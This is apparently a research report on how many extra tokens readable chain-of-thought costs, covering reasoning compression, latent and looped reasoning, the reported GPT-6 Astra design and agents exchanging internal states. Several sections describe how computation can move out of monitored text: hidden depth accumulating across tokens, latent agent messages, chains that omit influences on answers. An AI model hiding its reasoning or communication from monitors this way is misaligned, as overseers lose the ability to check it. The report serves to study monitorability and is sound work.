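A single test early in training couldn't distinguish the two, so researchers would have to follow both runs until accuracy stopped rising and repeat them several times, because drift can go in a different direction each time. The questions should include some that the starting model almost never solves, where drift is most likely. A third run could add the readability reward only at the end, to test whether repairing the text is easier than preventing drift.

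Measuring readability would be the hardest part. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that studies define it inconsistently, and that a chain of reasoning can be coherent from one sentence to the next but skip a step that only a strong model can fill in. A model might also learn to score well with whichever grader supplies the reward. The final check should therefore use people and models that took no part in the training, and ask them to work out the reasoning's conclusion instead of rating how clear it looks.

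## How many tokens readable reasoning adds

A model that reasons in plain sentences usually writes more than it needs to. Much of the excess may not help readers either, and developers can remove that part without making the text harder to follow. Readability adds only the difference in length between the shortest readable reasoning that solves a problem and the shortest unreadable reasoning that solves it equally often.

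### Repetition, connecting words and steps

A school problem shows what the extra tokens consist of. Jason had 20 lollipops, gave some to Denny and has 12 left. How many did he give away? *Chain of Draft* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses this problem to compare full sentences with shorthand. The versions below are simpler than the paper's, and each word, number and sign counts as one token.

| Version | Text | Tokens |
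|---|---|---|
| Wordy | Jason had 20 lollipops. Now he has 12. To find how many he gave away, subtract 12 from 20. 20 − 12 = 8. So Jason gave away 8 lollipops. | 30 |
| Readable | He gave away the difference: 20 − 12 = 8. | 10 |
| Shorthand | 20 − 12 = 8 | 5 |
| Direct answer | 8 | 1 |

The wordy version repeats itself, using 20 more tokens than the readable one to restate the problem, announce the calculation and give the answer twice. The readable version has five more tokens than the shorthand, for connecting words that show why subtracting answers the question. The shorthand has four more tokens than the direct answer. These are the calculation itself, which a weak model may need to get the answer right.

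Readability adds only the five connecting words. A readability rule doesn't require repetition, and a model that needs the calculation would write it anyway. Comparing the wordy version with the shorthand would put the increase at 25 tokens, which is five times too high.

In real reasoning, it is hard to tell which words help the model solve the problem. Checking a result twice may catch a mistake on one problem and be unnecessary on another, and even connecting words can help the model compute.

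### Four ways to write less

The simplest method is to ask for short notes. Xu and colleagues told two leading models of 2024 to think step by step using at most five words per step, and gave them handwritten examples. The table shows the results on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Model | Direct answer | Full sentences | Short notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3%, 1 token | 95.4%, 205 tokens | 91.1%, 44 tokens |
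| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6%, 1 token | 95.8%, 190 tokens | 91.4%, 40 tokens |

The notes used almost four fifths fewer tokens but lowered accuracy by more than 4 percentage points. On simpler questions about coin flips, both models got everything right with either style. Without the examples, Claude got only 65.5% of the school problems right when it wrote notes, barely more than when it answered directly. Xu and colleagues suspect that models have seen little writing of this kind in training.

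Developers can also train a model to leave out unimportant tokens. *TokenSkip* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a separate language model to score how much each token in a correct solution mattered. Equations scored high, and connecting words such as "so" and "since" scored low. The researchers deleted the low-scoring tokens and trained models on what remained. Qwen2.5-14B then used 181 tokens per GSM8K problem instead of 313, and its accuracy fell by less than 0.4 points. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B lost 8 points when it wrote about half its usual number of tokens.

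A third method is to reward short answers during reinforcement learning. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compare three versions:

- Training cuts every attempt off after a fixed number of tokens, so only long attempts suffer.
- The prompt contains a target length, and the model loses reward for missing it in either direction.
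- The software compares each attempt with the others on the same question.

In the last version, a correct attempt receives a bonus proportional to

0.5 − (its length − shortest length) ÷ (longest length − shortest length).

If three correct attempts take 1,000, 1,500 and 3,000 tokens, their values are 0.5, 0.25 and −0.5. A wrong attempt can lose reward for being long but never gains any for being short.

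None of these rewards distinguishes repetition from connecting words or necessary steps. *Correct Concise and Complete Multistage Training for Adaptive Reasoning* targets repetition more directly by penalising tokens after the first correct answer, since a model often keeps writing after it has solved the problem. The penalty shortened responses by an average of 28% in models with 8 billion parameters and 40% in models with 32 billion, with minor losses in performance.

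In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) tested several length penalties on two small models and found that, early in training, the penalties may also hinder a model from learning to reason at all.

Finally, a model can reason in a language that takes fewer tokens. *EfficientXLang* (2025) reports that languages other than English saved tokens on easier tasks with little effect on accuracy, although most models still reasoned best in English. Chinese doesn't always take fewer tokens than English, at least in programming prompts, despite the popular belief that it does. *Chinese Language Is Not More Efficient Than English in Vibe Coding* (2026) found that one model needed 1.28 times as many tokens with Chinese prompts as with English ones, and another 0.98 times as many. Requiring readable reasoning rules out savings from other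 languages only if the reasoning must be in English.

### A minimum number of tokens for each problem

A model eventually fails if its reasoning is shortened enough. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, gave several models the same mathematics questions with 31 different prompts. Some prompts asked for bullet points, numbers only, bad grammar or Chinese, and others limited the number of words or steps.

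For most questions, a model answered correctly with nearly every prompt that led it to write more than a certain number of tokens, and got it wrong with nearly every prompt that led it to write fewer. Lee and colleagues call this number the question's token complexity. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one competition question, the token complexity was about 53, and only two of the 31 prompts were exceptions.

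The researchers estimated the cut-off by trying each observed length and keeping the one that best separated right answers from wrong ones. These cut-offs classified about 90% to 97% of answers correctly, depending on the model and the test. The figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each cut-off after seeing the answers, and because a question that a model always or never gets right automatically fits a cut-off.

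A problem's token complexity is the minimum number of tokens a model needs to solve it in any style. This minimum limits how much shorthand can save, which supports the argument that readability adds few tokens when a model has to write anyway. If the minimum is 53 tokens and a readable solution takes 80, shorthand can save at most 27.

The results also suggest that style matters much less than length. The table compares scores for bullet points, which are easy to read, and ungrammatical notes of similar length on 500 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test.

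| Model | Bullet points | Ungrammatical notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75%, 185 tokens | 79%, 189 tokens |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76%, 167 tokens | 77%, 173 tokens |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70%, 194 tokens | 68%, 217 tokens |

Bullet points did worse in GPT-4o and better in Llama, and differences this small could partly be chance. Another weakness of the comparison is that the ungrammatical notes are readable too, such as one that begins "lemme help u with this". None of the prompts produced reasoning that a person couldn't follow, so the study can't show how short unreadable reasoning could be.

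The minimum number of tokens also depends on the model. On GSM8K, Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed an average of 18 tokens and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku needed 42, though both got at least 95% of the problems right with ordinary reasoning. Training might lower the minimum further than any prompt can.

Lee and colleagues used their estimates to calculate how much shorter the reasoning could get without any loss of accuracy.

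| Model | School problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 266 → 24 tokens (91% less) | 635 → 172 tokens (73% less) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200 → 18 tokens (91% less) | 373 → 105 tokens (72% less) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 195 → 27 tokens (86% less) | 549 → 93 tokens (83% less) |

No model could achieve this full reduction, because it would have to know in advance exactly how many tokens each question needs. Asking for concise reasoning shortened it by only 14% to 32%. Part of the possible reduction on school math problems comes from questions that need no written reasoning. In tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly answered more than half of GSM8K without any.

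The reasoning on harder problems can be shortened by a smaller percentage, but by more tokens. GPT-4o could save at most 242 tokens on an average school problem and 463 on a competition problem.

### Savings on easy and hard problems

Newer reasoning models write thousands of tokens where GPT-4o wrote hundreds, so they may have more to cut. *CRISP* (2026) describes a way to shorten their reasoning without checking any answers. One copy of a model gets a problem with an instruction to be concise, and another gets the problem alone. Training moves the second copy's next-token probabilities towards the first's. Every 50 steps, the second copy's weights replace the first's, which makes the first copy even more concise.

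The researchers tried a general instruction to be concise and a cautious one that told the model not to shorten its reasoning too much on hard problems. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from Alibaba.

| Test | Original accuracy | General instruction | Cautious instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.7% | 95.7%, 57% fewer tokens | 95.7%, 32% fewer tokens |
| AIME 2024 | 76.2% | 72.9%, 33% fewer tokens | 75.0%, 17% fewer tokens |
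| AIME 2025 | 70.4% | 58.8%, 28% fewer tokens | 65.8%, 18% fewer tokens |

The general instruction was to avoid elaboration, redundant steps and restating the problem, not to use bad grammar. On MATH-500, the model could therefore drop more than half of its text, probably mostly repetition, without becoming less accurate. On AIME 2025, a smaller cut lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, so it must have removed necessary steps. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, although the model attempted each one eight times.

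With the cautious instruction, accuracy held until the reasoning on MATH-500 was about half its original length. Further training shortened it little more, while accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to about 57%. *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which accuracy stays within 90% of its original level over a wide range of compression and then collapses. Accuracy was more fragile in mathematics than on general tasks. According to *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), too much pressure to be brief can make a model repeat itself, which lengthens its output and lowers its accuracy.

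Other studies also found that reasoning can be shortened more on easy problems. *ConPress* (2026) shortened it most on the easiest levels of MATH-500. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), training cut the reasoning to a median of two tokens on problems that the model could solve directly, but the model still used about 14,900 tokens on a difficult problem about fractions.

Two studies of very small models instead found larger token savings on the hardest problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in *ExpThink* (2026) used 60% fewer tokens on the easiest fifth of MATH-500 and 73% fewer on the hardest fifth. In *TRiMS* (2026), a model of the same size used 78% fewer on fairly easy problems and 84% fewer on the hardest.

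*ExpThink* offers an explanation: the small model was rambling. Before training, many of its attempts at hard problems hit the 16,384-token limit and still failed. Training it to be brief made it considerably more accurate on those problems. Stronger models seem to ramble less. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) stopped models early on difficult AIME problems, which saved 20% of the tokens in an older 7-billion-parameter model at similar accuracy, but less in the more capable Qwen3 models.

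As models improve, their reasoning on hard problems may therefore contain less repetition to remove. None of these studies counted connecting words separately, so a large reduction doesn't mean that readability added many tokens.

How much text a model needs to write depends on the kind of problem as well as its size. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on lists of increasing length. The number of reasoning tokens levelled off when the task was to find the largest number, which a transformer can do in parallel, but kept growing on problems that the model had to break into many small steps.

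### What compression removed and how much training restored

Compression can also remove information that a reader needs. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, researchers shortened the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and then tried to repair it. They penalised an attempt for length only if it was longer than the median and all eight attempts at the question were correct.

Another model rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). The monitorability score is the square root of the product of the two ratings.

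For the repair, the researchers rewarded chains of thought that helped predict the model's own output:

reward = [ln P(output given its own chain) − ln(average P(output given each chain sampled for that question))] ÷ length of the output.

Suppose the model wrote two chains and the output is one token. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after the chain that produced it and 0.2 after the other, the average is 0.5 and the reward is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.5) = 0.47. If the output is equally likely after both chains, the reward is zero. The researchers capped the reward so that training concentrated on the least informative chains. They also penalised the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain, to discourage it from giving its words private meanings.

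| Test | Version | Median tokens | Monitorability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Original | 258 | 3.96 | 78.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | Compressed | 89 | 3.87 | 75.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | Repaired | 119 | 3.91 | 76.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | Original | 881 | 3.79 | 50.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | Compressed | 261 | 3.48 | 44.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | Repaired | 384 | 3.66 | 46.6% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Original | 2,646 | 3.87 | 77.9% |
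| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Compressed | 1,255 | 3.63 | 58.8% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Repaired | 1,637 | 3.69 | 64.2% |

On GPQA Diamond, the repair restored 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the token savings. On AIME, it restored only 24% of the monitorability and kept 72% of the savings. When the researchers started from a less compressed version of the model, the repair restored 54% on AIME but kept only slightly more than a fifth of the savings.

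The paper describes the effect of compression on accuracy as slight, which is right for MMLU-Pro but not for AIME, where accuracy fell by 19 points. At the example price of 0.001 cents per token, compression saved about 1.4 cents on an AIME problem. That saving would outweigh the lost accuracy only if a correct answer were worth less than about 7 cents.

Compression mainly removed steps rather than making the language unreadable. On GPQA Diamond, coverage fell from 3.67 to 3.24 while the combined score fell less, so legibility fell less than coverage. The repair also made the model more accurate on all three tests, so at least some of the 123 tokens it added on GPQA Diamond probably helped the model itself and shouldn't be counted as tokens added for readability. But the 123 tokens restored only about half of what readers had lost.

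Compressed reasoning can still contain the evidence a monitor needs. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added misleading cues to questions, such as a claim that most doctors favour a particular wrong diagnosis. A monitor read the chain of thought to judge whether the cue had changed the answer. The monitor generally worked about as well on models trained with length penalties as on the original models, except after very heavy compression. Acknowledging a cue's influence may take only one sentence, which a model can keep even when it drops most other text.

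In 11 of 15 settings, the shorter reasoning was less useful for predicting how a model would answer similar questions, mainly because the models' answers had become less consistent. In one case, predictions improved slightly even though the reasoning was 65% shorter.

Studies of hints disagree more sharply. Little (2026), in *Length Penalties Make Chain-of-Thought Less Monitorable*, found that hints influenced two compressed Qwen3 models about as much as before compression, but a monitor detected the influence less often. *Side Effects of Length Penalty in RL* reports that faithfulness on a hint test increased under a length penalty. The type and strength of the penalty probably matter, so no single figure shows how much monitorability is lost per token saved.

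### Expanding shorthand only for its readers

Some shorthand is readable only to specialists. *Sketch-of-Thought* (2025) gives the example of a physician who uses a few acronyms for a condition that would take paragraphs to explain to anyone else. If a model's reasoning only had to be readable to experts, the model could leave out those paragraphs.

Another program can also expand shorthand when someone wants to read it. Xia and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a solution with its less important words removed, and it wrote out the steps in full. In their GSM8K test, short reasoning saved Qwen2.5-14B 132 tokens per problem. If users asked to see one solution in 100, and each expansion took 313 tokens, readability would add about 3 tokens per problem on average instead of 132.

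The expanded text is a reconstruction, however. In one example, it contained equations that weren't in the original reasoning. If the shorthand leaves out a step, the second model has to guess it, and may supply a correct step where the first model made a mistake. Expansion also saves no tokens if a monitor has to read every solution in full sentences.

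## What hidden computation would save

Shorthand reduces the number of tokens, but the remaining steps still appear as text. A developer could try to save more by moving whole steps into the model's internal numbers. Rule (c), which limits how much reasoning may happen out of sight, would prevent that, and the savings lost would depend on how well hidden computation works. Researchers have mainly tried two designs, one that feeds the model's last internal vector back in place of a word and one that runs the same layers several times for each token.

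### Feeding the last vector back in

Coconut, the 2024 design by Hao and colleagues, uses the first method. On a school math problem, the software inserts a marker after the question to start the hidden phase. The model then produces six continuous thoughts. A second marker ends the phase, and the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

The researchers tested the design on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The token counts in the table include continuous thoughts, because each one takes a forward pass, as a token does.

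| Test | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 16.5%, 2.2 tokens | 42.9%, 25.0 tokens | 34.1%, 8.2 tokens |
| Logic puzzles that need search | 76.7%, 8.2 tokens | 77.5%, 49.4 tokens | 97.0%, 14.2 tokens |

Coconut needed about 70% fewer passes than written reasoning on both tests, but it was less accurate in mathematics and more accurate on the puzzles. The control model without continuous thoughts did almost as well as Coconut on the puzzles but scored only 21.6% in mathematics. The continuous thoughts therefore helped in mathematics, though less than written reasoning did.

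At the example price of 0.001 cents per token, Coconut saved 0.017 cents per math problem but lowered accuracy by 8.8 percentage points. That trade is worthwhile only if a correct answer is worth less than about 0.2 cents.

### Hidden steps in larger models

Later methods matched written reasoning on GPT-2 but fell behind on bigger models. Fan, Svete and Lee nearly closed the gap with a method called LOTUS (*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, 2026). The table shows accuracy on GSM8K when the written solutions contain only equations.

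| Model | Written reasoning | Earlier hidden method | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (0.1 billion parameters) | 42.7% | 42.6% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 58.4% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 71.5% | 62.3% | 70.0% |

LOTUS places 150 blank positions after the question, in six blocks of 25, one for each step of the solution. The model processes all the positions in parallel for six rounds, adding each round's output to the next round's input. It therefore needs only six rounds in sequence, however many tokens a written solution would have had. During training, the researchers compared the final vector at each position with the matching token of a written solution.

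On the 3-billion-parameter model, hidden reasoning took 133 milliseconds, compared with 339 for written reasoning. When the written solutions were in full sentences, the times were 141 and 964 milliseconds, which Fan and colleagues report as a 6.9-fold speedup. Accuracy in that case was nearly the same (68.1% and 68.4%).

Most of that speedup, 625 of the 823 milliseconds, comes from switching from sentences to bare equations, which anyone with the question in front of them can read. The equations were also more accurate than the sentences. Hiding the computation accounts for only the remaining 200 milliseconds or so.

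LOTUS saves time but not arithmetic. Six rounds over 150 positions amount to 900 token-sized computations, while GPT-2's written solutions in the Coconut experiment took about 25 tokens. The extra work adds little time when a chip handles one question at a time, as in these measurements, because much of the chip would otherwise be idle. A company that serves many users at once can use that idle capacity for other questions, so the extra arithmetic would cost it more.

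The method's training also used a written solution for every question, and almost all the test questions take at most six steps. Fan and colleagues didn't test problems that take thousands of steps, or problems that nobody has solved in writing.

LOTUS's hidden steps are partly readable. When the researchers translated the final vectors into words, the top-ranked token matched the corresponding token in the written solution 70.9% of the time. A monitor could use such a translation, but the model computes its answer from the vectors, which may contain information the translation misses.

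### Running the same layers again

Looped transformers add computation before each token instead of replacing a chain of tokens. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a model with 3.5 billion parameters and only eight layers. It produces each token in four stages:

1. The first two layers turn the text into vectors.
2. The middle four layers combine these vectors with a random starting state and produce a new state.
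3. The same four layers process the new state, again together with the vectors from stage 1. They can do this any number of times.
4. The last two layers turn the final state into probabilities for the next token.

With 32 rounds, the computation passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The researchers varied the number of rounds at random during training so that users could choose it later. The model can still write out a chain of thought, with more computation for each token.

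After training on 180 billion tokens, the looped model got 9.0% of GSM8K right, compared with 1.8% for a standard model with the same number of parameters. But the looped model also used far more computation. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training it took nearly as much as training a standard model with 32 billion parameters.

They also list scores for such a model, OLMo 2, after the same amount of training text as their finished model, 800 billion tokens.

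| Test | Looped model, 3.5 billion parameters | OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K, lenient scoring) | 34.6% | 32.4% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12.6% | 5.7% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 38.2% | 54.7% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 31.4% | 59.5% |

The two models learned from different texts, so this isn't a controlled comparison. It still suggests that looping can make up for having fewer parameters in mathematics, but not in knowledge of facts. The looped model had only about a ninth as many parameters in which to store facts. It was at least as good at mathematics as the other model but did much worse on tests of knowledge.

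### Looping when the computation is equal

To find out what a ban on looping would lose, researchers have to compare a looped model with the best standard model that the same training computation could have produced. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, note that running a model N times per token multiplies its training computation by about N. Ouro, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs all its layers four times, should therefore be compared with a standard model of about 10.4 billion parameters.

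Until recently, looped models usually lost such comparisons. *SMELT* (2026) cites an estimate by Schwethelm and colleagues that running a block of layers r times is worth only r^0.46 separate blocks. Two runs are then worth 1.4 blocks, four are worth 1.9 and 32 are worth 4.9.

Looping does better in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer contains many components, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. A developer can make the layers narrower to offset the extra arithmetic of a second round, then add experts to restore the number of parameters. The SMELT researchers did this with models of up to 54 billion parameters. They ran the middle half of the layers twice while keeping arithmetic per token, total parameters and memory for stored numbers close to those of a standard model.

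The looped models learned to predict text equally well with 6.8% to 10.0% less training computation at a budget of 10²⁰ operations, and with 14.7% to 18.0% less at 10²¹. The saving might therefore grow with scale. Extending the trend to 10²² gives a saving of about 20% to 24%, but some of the uncertainty ranges at that budget run from zero to about 50%.

Two rounds worked best in these experiments. In *LoopCoder-v2*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same for 7-billion-parameter programming models they trained on 18 trillion tokens.

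| Rounds | SMELT: error in predicting unseen text (lower is better) | LoopCoder-v2: software problems solved (SWE-bench Verified) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9445 | 43.0% |
| 2 | 1.9257 | 64.4% |
| 3 | 1.9385 | 27.6% |
| 4 | 1.9360 | 22.4% |

The collapse after two rounds in LoopCoder-v2 probably has a special cause. To save time, the model works on different rounds of neighbouring tokens simultaneously, so each token receives the previous token's state instead of its own. Yang and colleagues argue that every round suffers from this mismatch, while each additional round helps less. The two-round model also does about twice the arithmetic per token, so the jump from 43.0% to 64.4% isn't a gain at equal computation. In the SMELT experiment, where the budgets were equal, three and four rounds were still slightly better than one.

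Gao and colleagues trained Loopie, a looped model with 20 billion parameters that runs each layer twice. They compared it with a standard 30-billion-parameter model that took equally long to train. Loopie trailed at first but overtook the standard model after about 600 billion tokens and stayed ahead until the comparison ended at 800 billion.

Loopie's advantage comes largely from how chips use memory. The researchers estimate that it does 42% more arithmetic per token than the standard model. But during training, the chips have to store intermediate results for fewer layers, and the freed memory lets them process larger batches more efficiently. The advantage might be larger or smaller on different hardware.

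A model that saves computation in training can also need more of it for each answer. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026), a looped model with four or five rounds matched a standard model twice its size on reasoning tests after equal training computation. It needed extra computation for each answer to do so, and it was worse overall.

These tests may underestimate the value of additional rounds on unfamiliar problems. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers on an artificial task. Accuracy on familiar problems levelled off after a few rounds, but accuracy on unfamiliar ones kept rising as they trained with more rounds. A developer who uses familiar problems to choose the number of rounds may therefore choose too few. But longer written reasoning had the same benefit in their experiments with language models, so the benefit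 didn't depend on hiding the reasoning.

### Looped models still write

Written reasoning still helps looped models. Yang and colleagues trained a version of their two-round model to write out its reasoning, and its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, rose from 35.4% to 62.3%. They conclude that looping and writing strengthen each other, since writing alone didn't help their standard model on such tasks. Loopie also reasons in text, and its final training allowed responses of up to 64,000 tokens.

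A looped model could in principle write less. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a construction in which the model computes steps internally and writes down only every Lth one. With L = 10, a model following 1,000 card shuffles would write 100 lines instead of 1,000. A reader could still check the order of the cards after every tenth shuffle, but would have to work out the nine in between. According to the paper, larger gaps may be harder to learn because the text then shows less of the computation.

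### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*, wrote that GPT-6 Astra's reported looped design is commercially appealing because looped models can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. The savings in the SMELT experiments were much smaller, at 7% to 18%. A looped model could plausibly have 50% to 90% fewer parameters, but running half as many layers twice doesn't reduce the arithmetic.

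Kahn also mentions that hidden reasoning makes it harder for competitors to train their models on a company's reasoning text. A company might value that even if looping saved no computation.

Several safety experts objected to the reported design. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Jakub Pachocki said Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and OpenAI researchers said the company had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

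If Pachocki's figure covers everything that happens between two tokens, looping by itself makes little difference to a monitor. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports an argument that a model with 32 layers run twice is no harder to monitor than one with 64 layers run once. Looping then resembles adding layers, which developers have always done. The post's author guesses that Astra uses three or four rounds. A sensible version of rule (c) would limit total depth, whether from loops or separate layers.

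But doubling the depth may have a large effect. The post mentions an estimate from research on no-CoT time horizons that 1.3 times as many layers would double the horizon. If so, twice as many layers would make it about six times as long, close to the increase that AISI measured between earlier models and Astra. The researchers who made the estimate had little confidence in it, and repeating layers probably helps less than adding new ones. The researcher Geoffrey Irving argues more generally that a limit on depth guarantees little unless it is very low, and that a limit in the hundreds is effectively no limit.

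Ryan Greenblatt worries that OpenAI could later raise the number of rounds. This is possible only with looped models, because a standard model's depth is fixed once training begins. A company could save compute by training a looped model with few rounds, then use more afterwards. Geiping and colleagues' model can run 64 rounds, though it rarely ran that many in training. Other models don't benefit from extra rounds. LOTUS, for example, trained with six and got slightly worse with a seventh. More rounds might therefore require more training, and the published experiments give companies little reason to go far beyond two.

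Another objection is that a limit for each token may not limit a whole answer. In a looped model, each round produces its own set of stored numbers, which the model looks up when processing later tokens. These sets take up memory, so a developer may let later rounds overwrite the numbers from earlier ones, as Geiping and colleagues' design allows.

Suppose a model runs ten rounds of computation per token but can store only five sets of numbers for each token. Round 6 then overwrites the numbers from round 1. In round 1 of the next token, the model looks up what round 6 computed for the previous token. The hidden computation can continue from there and get about five rounds deeper with every token. After 1,000 tokens, it could be about 5,000 rounds deep without any intermediate result passing through the text. The model would still have to write those 1,000 tokens, but they could be any text.

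Pachocki didn't say in his statement whether Astra shares storage like this, or whether he measured depth per token or over a whole answer. Astra's performance without written reasoning can't settle the question either, since better pretraining could also explain that performance. To enforce a limit on hidden depth, an outside evaluator would need to know how the model stores its numbers as well as how many rounds it runs.

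### Agents that exchange internal states

Computation can also move out of text when several agents work together. Agents usually send each other written messages, but one agent can pass on its stored numbers instead. In *Agent Primitives* (2026), software joins the first agent's numbers to the second's at every layer and adjusts their positions so that they form one continuous sequence. The second agent can then use what the first has read as though it had read the same text itself.

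*Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) tested a selective version on FanOutQA, a set of questions that draw on many documents. The receiving agent first describes what information it needs, and the software drops the 75% of the stored numbers that seem least relevant. Accuracy was 14.7 percentage points higher than when agents of the same size exchanged text messages, and the median task took less than a third of the time. These figures are for the most accurate of several settings, so they may somewhat overstate the method's benefits.

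Agents can exchange states even if they are different models. The method in *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) outperformed exchanging text in 33 of 36 combinations of tasks and Qwen3 models in one of its two test settings.

Part of the advantage on FanOutQA may arise because written summaries can leave out evidence the receiver needs. An agent could instead forward the relevant passages word for word. The receiver would have to process them again, but the sender wouldn't have to compose anything, and a monitor could read exactly what the receiver got. Researchers would have to test this option before attributing all 14.7 points to hidden communication.

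### What a limit would cost today

None of these experiments shows fully hidden reasoning beating text on problems that take current models thousands of tokens. On school mathematics, the best hidden method performs about as well as written equations and saves a fraction of a second. A ban on replacing the chain of thought with vectors therefore seems to sacrifice little or nothing on the hardest tasks at present, though companies may have better unpublished methods.

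Banning looped layers altogether would cost more. If a looped model takes 15% less computation to train than an equally good standard model, and training it costs $1 billion, the standard model would cost about $1.18 billion. Spread over 100 billion answers, the extra $180 million comes to about 0.18 cents per answer. OpenAI's reported choice of a looped design suggests that the company found some advantage, but it doesn't show how large the advantage was.

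A limit on depth would sacrifice less than a ban, because the successful looped models aren't much deeper than standard ones. The SMELT models run 1.5 times as many layers per token as standard models. Loopie runs 27 layers twice, for a total of 54, against 48 in the standard model. A rule that allowed 1.5 times the usual depth would permit both.

The main uncertainty is whether much deeper loops would be worthwhile on hard tasks at the scale of today's leading models. To find out, a company could train a standard model, a two-round model and a many-round model with the same data and total computation. All three would then learn to solve hard problems through reinforcement learning, writing as much or as little as needed.

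The models should also use equal amounts of compute when they answer. If a standard model writes 10,000 tokens, a model of the same size that runs all its layers four times can write only about 2,500 with the same compute. Its loops are worthwhile only if they replace at least three quarters of the text or make the answers more accurate. Testers should measure waiting time separately, on chips that serve many users at once. They should also include a standard model trained to write readable shorthand, so that they don't mistake savings from leaving out unnecessary words for savings from hidden computation.

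## What a reader needs beyond the steps the model needs

On hard tasks, making reasoning readable takes little extra work, but only for the steps the model has to write for itself anyway. A doctor who gets a diagnosis from a model may want to know everything that influenced it, or may want a justification that a less capable reader can check. The model may be able to reach the diagnosis without writing either. A readability rule that requires them adds work that has little to do with plain language.

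### How necessary reasoning can leave something out

The small model from the arithmetic example can do two calculations per pass and writes 12, 36, 32 and 4. Suppose the question adds that members get 1 off the result. The model can divide 32 by 8 and subtract 1 in the last pass, so it writes 12, 36, 32 and 3. It needed the earlier numbers to reach 3, but it wrote nothing about the membership discount.

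Anyone who checks the division will notice that 32 ÷ 8 isn't 3, but readers can't check a diagnosis this way, because several conclusions can look reasonable from the same notes.

Bürger and colleagues therefore replace the question of whether a model needs its chain of thought with four levels of necessity. The table illustrates them with a monitor checking whether a patient's age affected a diagnosis. Each level includes the requirements of the levels above it in the table.

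| Level | What the model needs to write for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The case is easy enough to diagnose at once |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model has to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but can then take age into account in a single pass |
| 2 | Letting age have its effect | Age slightly shifts many steps of the reasoning, so the model can't just add it at the end |
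| 3.m | Dealing with age for at least m passes in a row | Working out what the age implies takes a long calculation of its own |

The membership discount is at Level 1. At Level 2, the model can still leave a factor unmentioned, because each small shift fits into a pass it uses mainly for something else.

### Influences that almost never appear in the text

Bürger and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the records of thyroid patients. Each record had 22 entries, such as age, medication and laboratory values, and the model had to choose among ten conditions. The experiment had three parts:

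1. The model answered immediately. The researchers counted written reasoning as necessary only if the correct diagnosis then had a probability below 1%.
2. The model wrote up to 2,000 chains of thought from the full record, and up to 2,000 more after the researchers had deleted one entry.
3. Another model judged whether each chain that led to the correct diagnosis used the entry in its reasoning. Merely repeating the entry didn't count.

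The smallest share of correct answers that the entry can have influenced is

(accuracy with the entry − accuracy without it) ÷ accuracy with the entry.

If the model is right 50% of the time with the entry and 40% without it, the entry influenced at least 20% of the correct answers. The share may be higher, since the entry may also have influenced answers the model would have got right anyway. If only 5% of the correct chains use the entry, the text shows the entry's influence in at most a quarter of the correct answers it affected.

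The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never used either. These shares are averages over only those patients for whom deleting the entry lowered accuracy by more than 8 percentage points.

The model might have added these influences at the end, as with the membership discount. To test this, the researchers stopped chains written without the entry at the point where the model had settled on a diagnosis. They then put the entry back into the record but kept the numbers stored for the chain unchanged, so the entry could affect only the final answer. This produced about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have worked through the reasoning, which puts both entries at Level 2 or higher.

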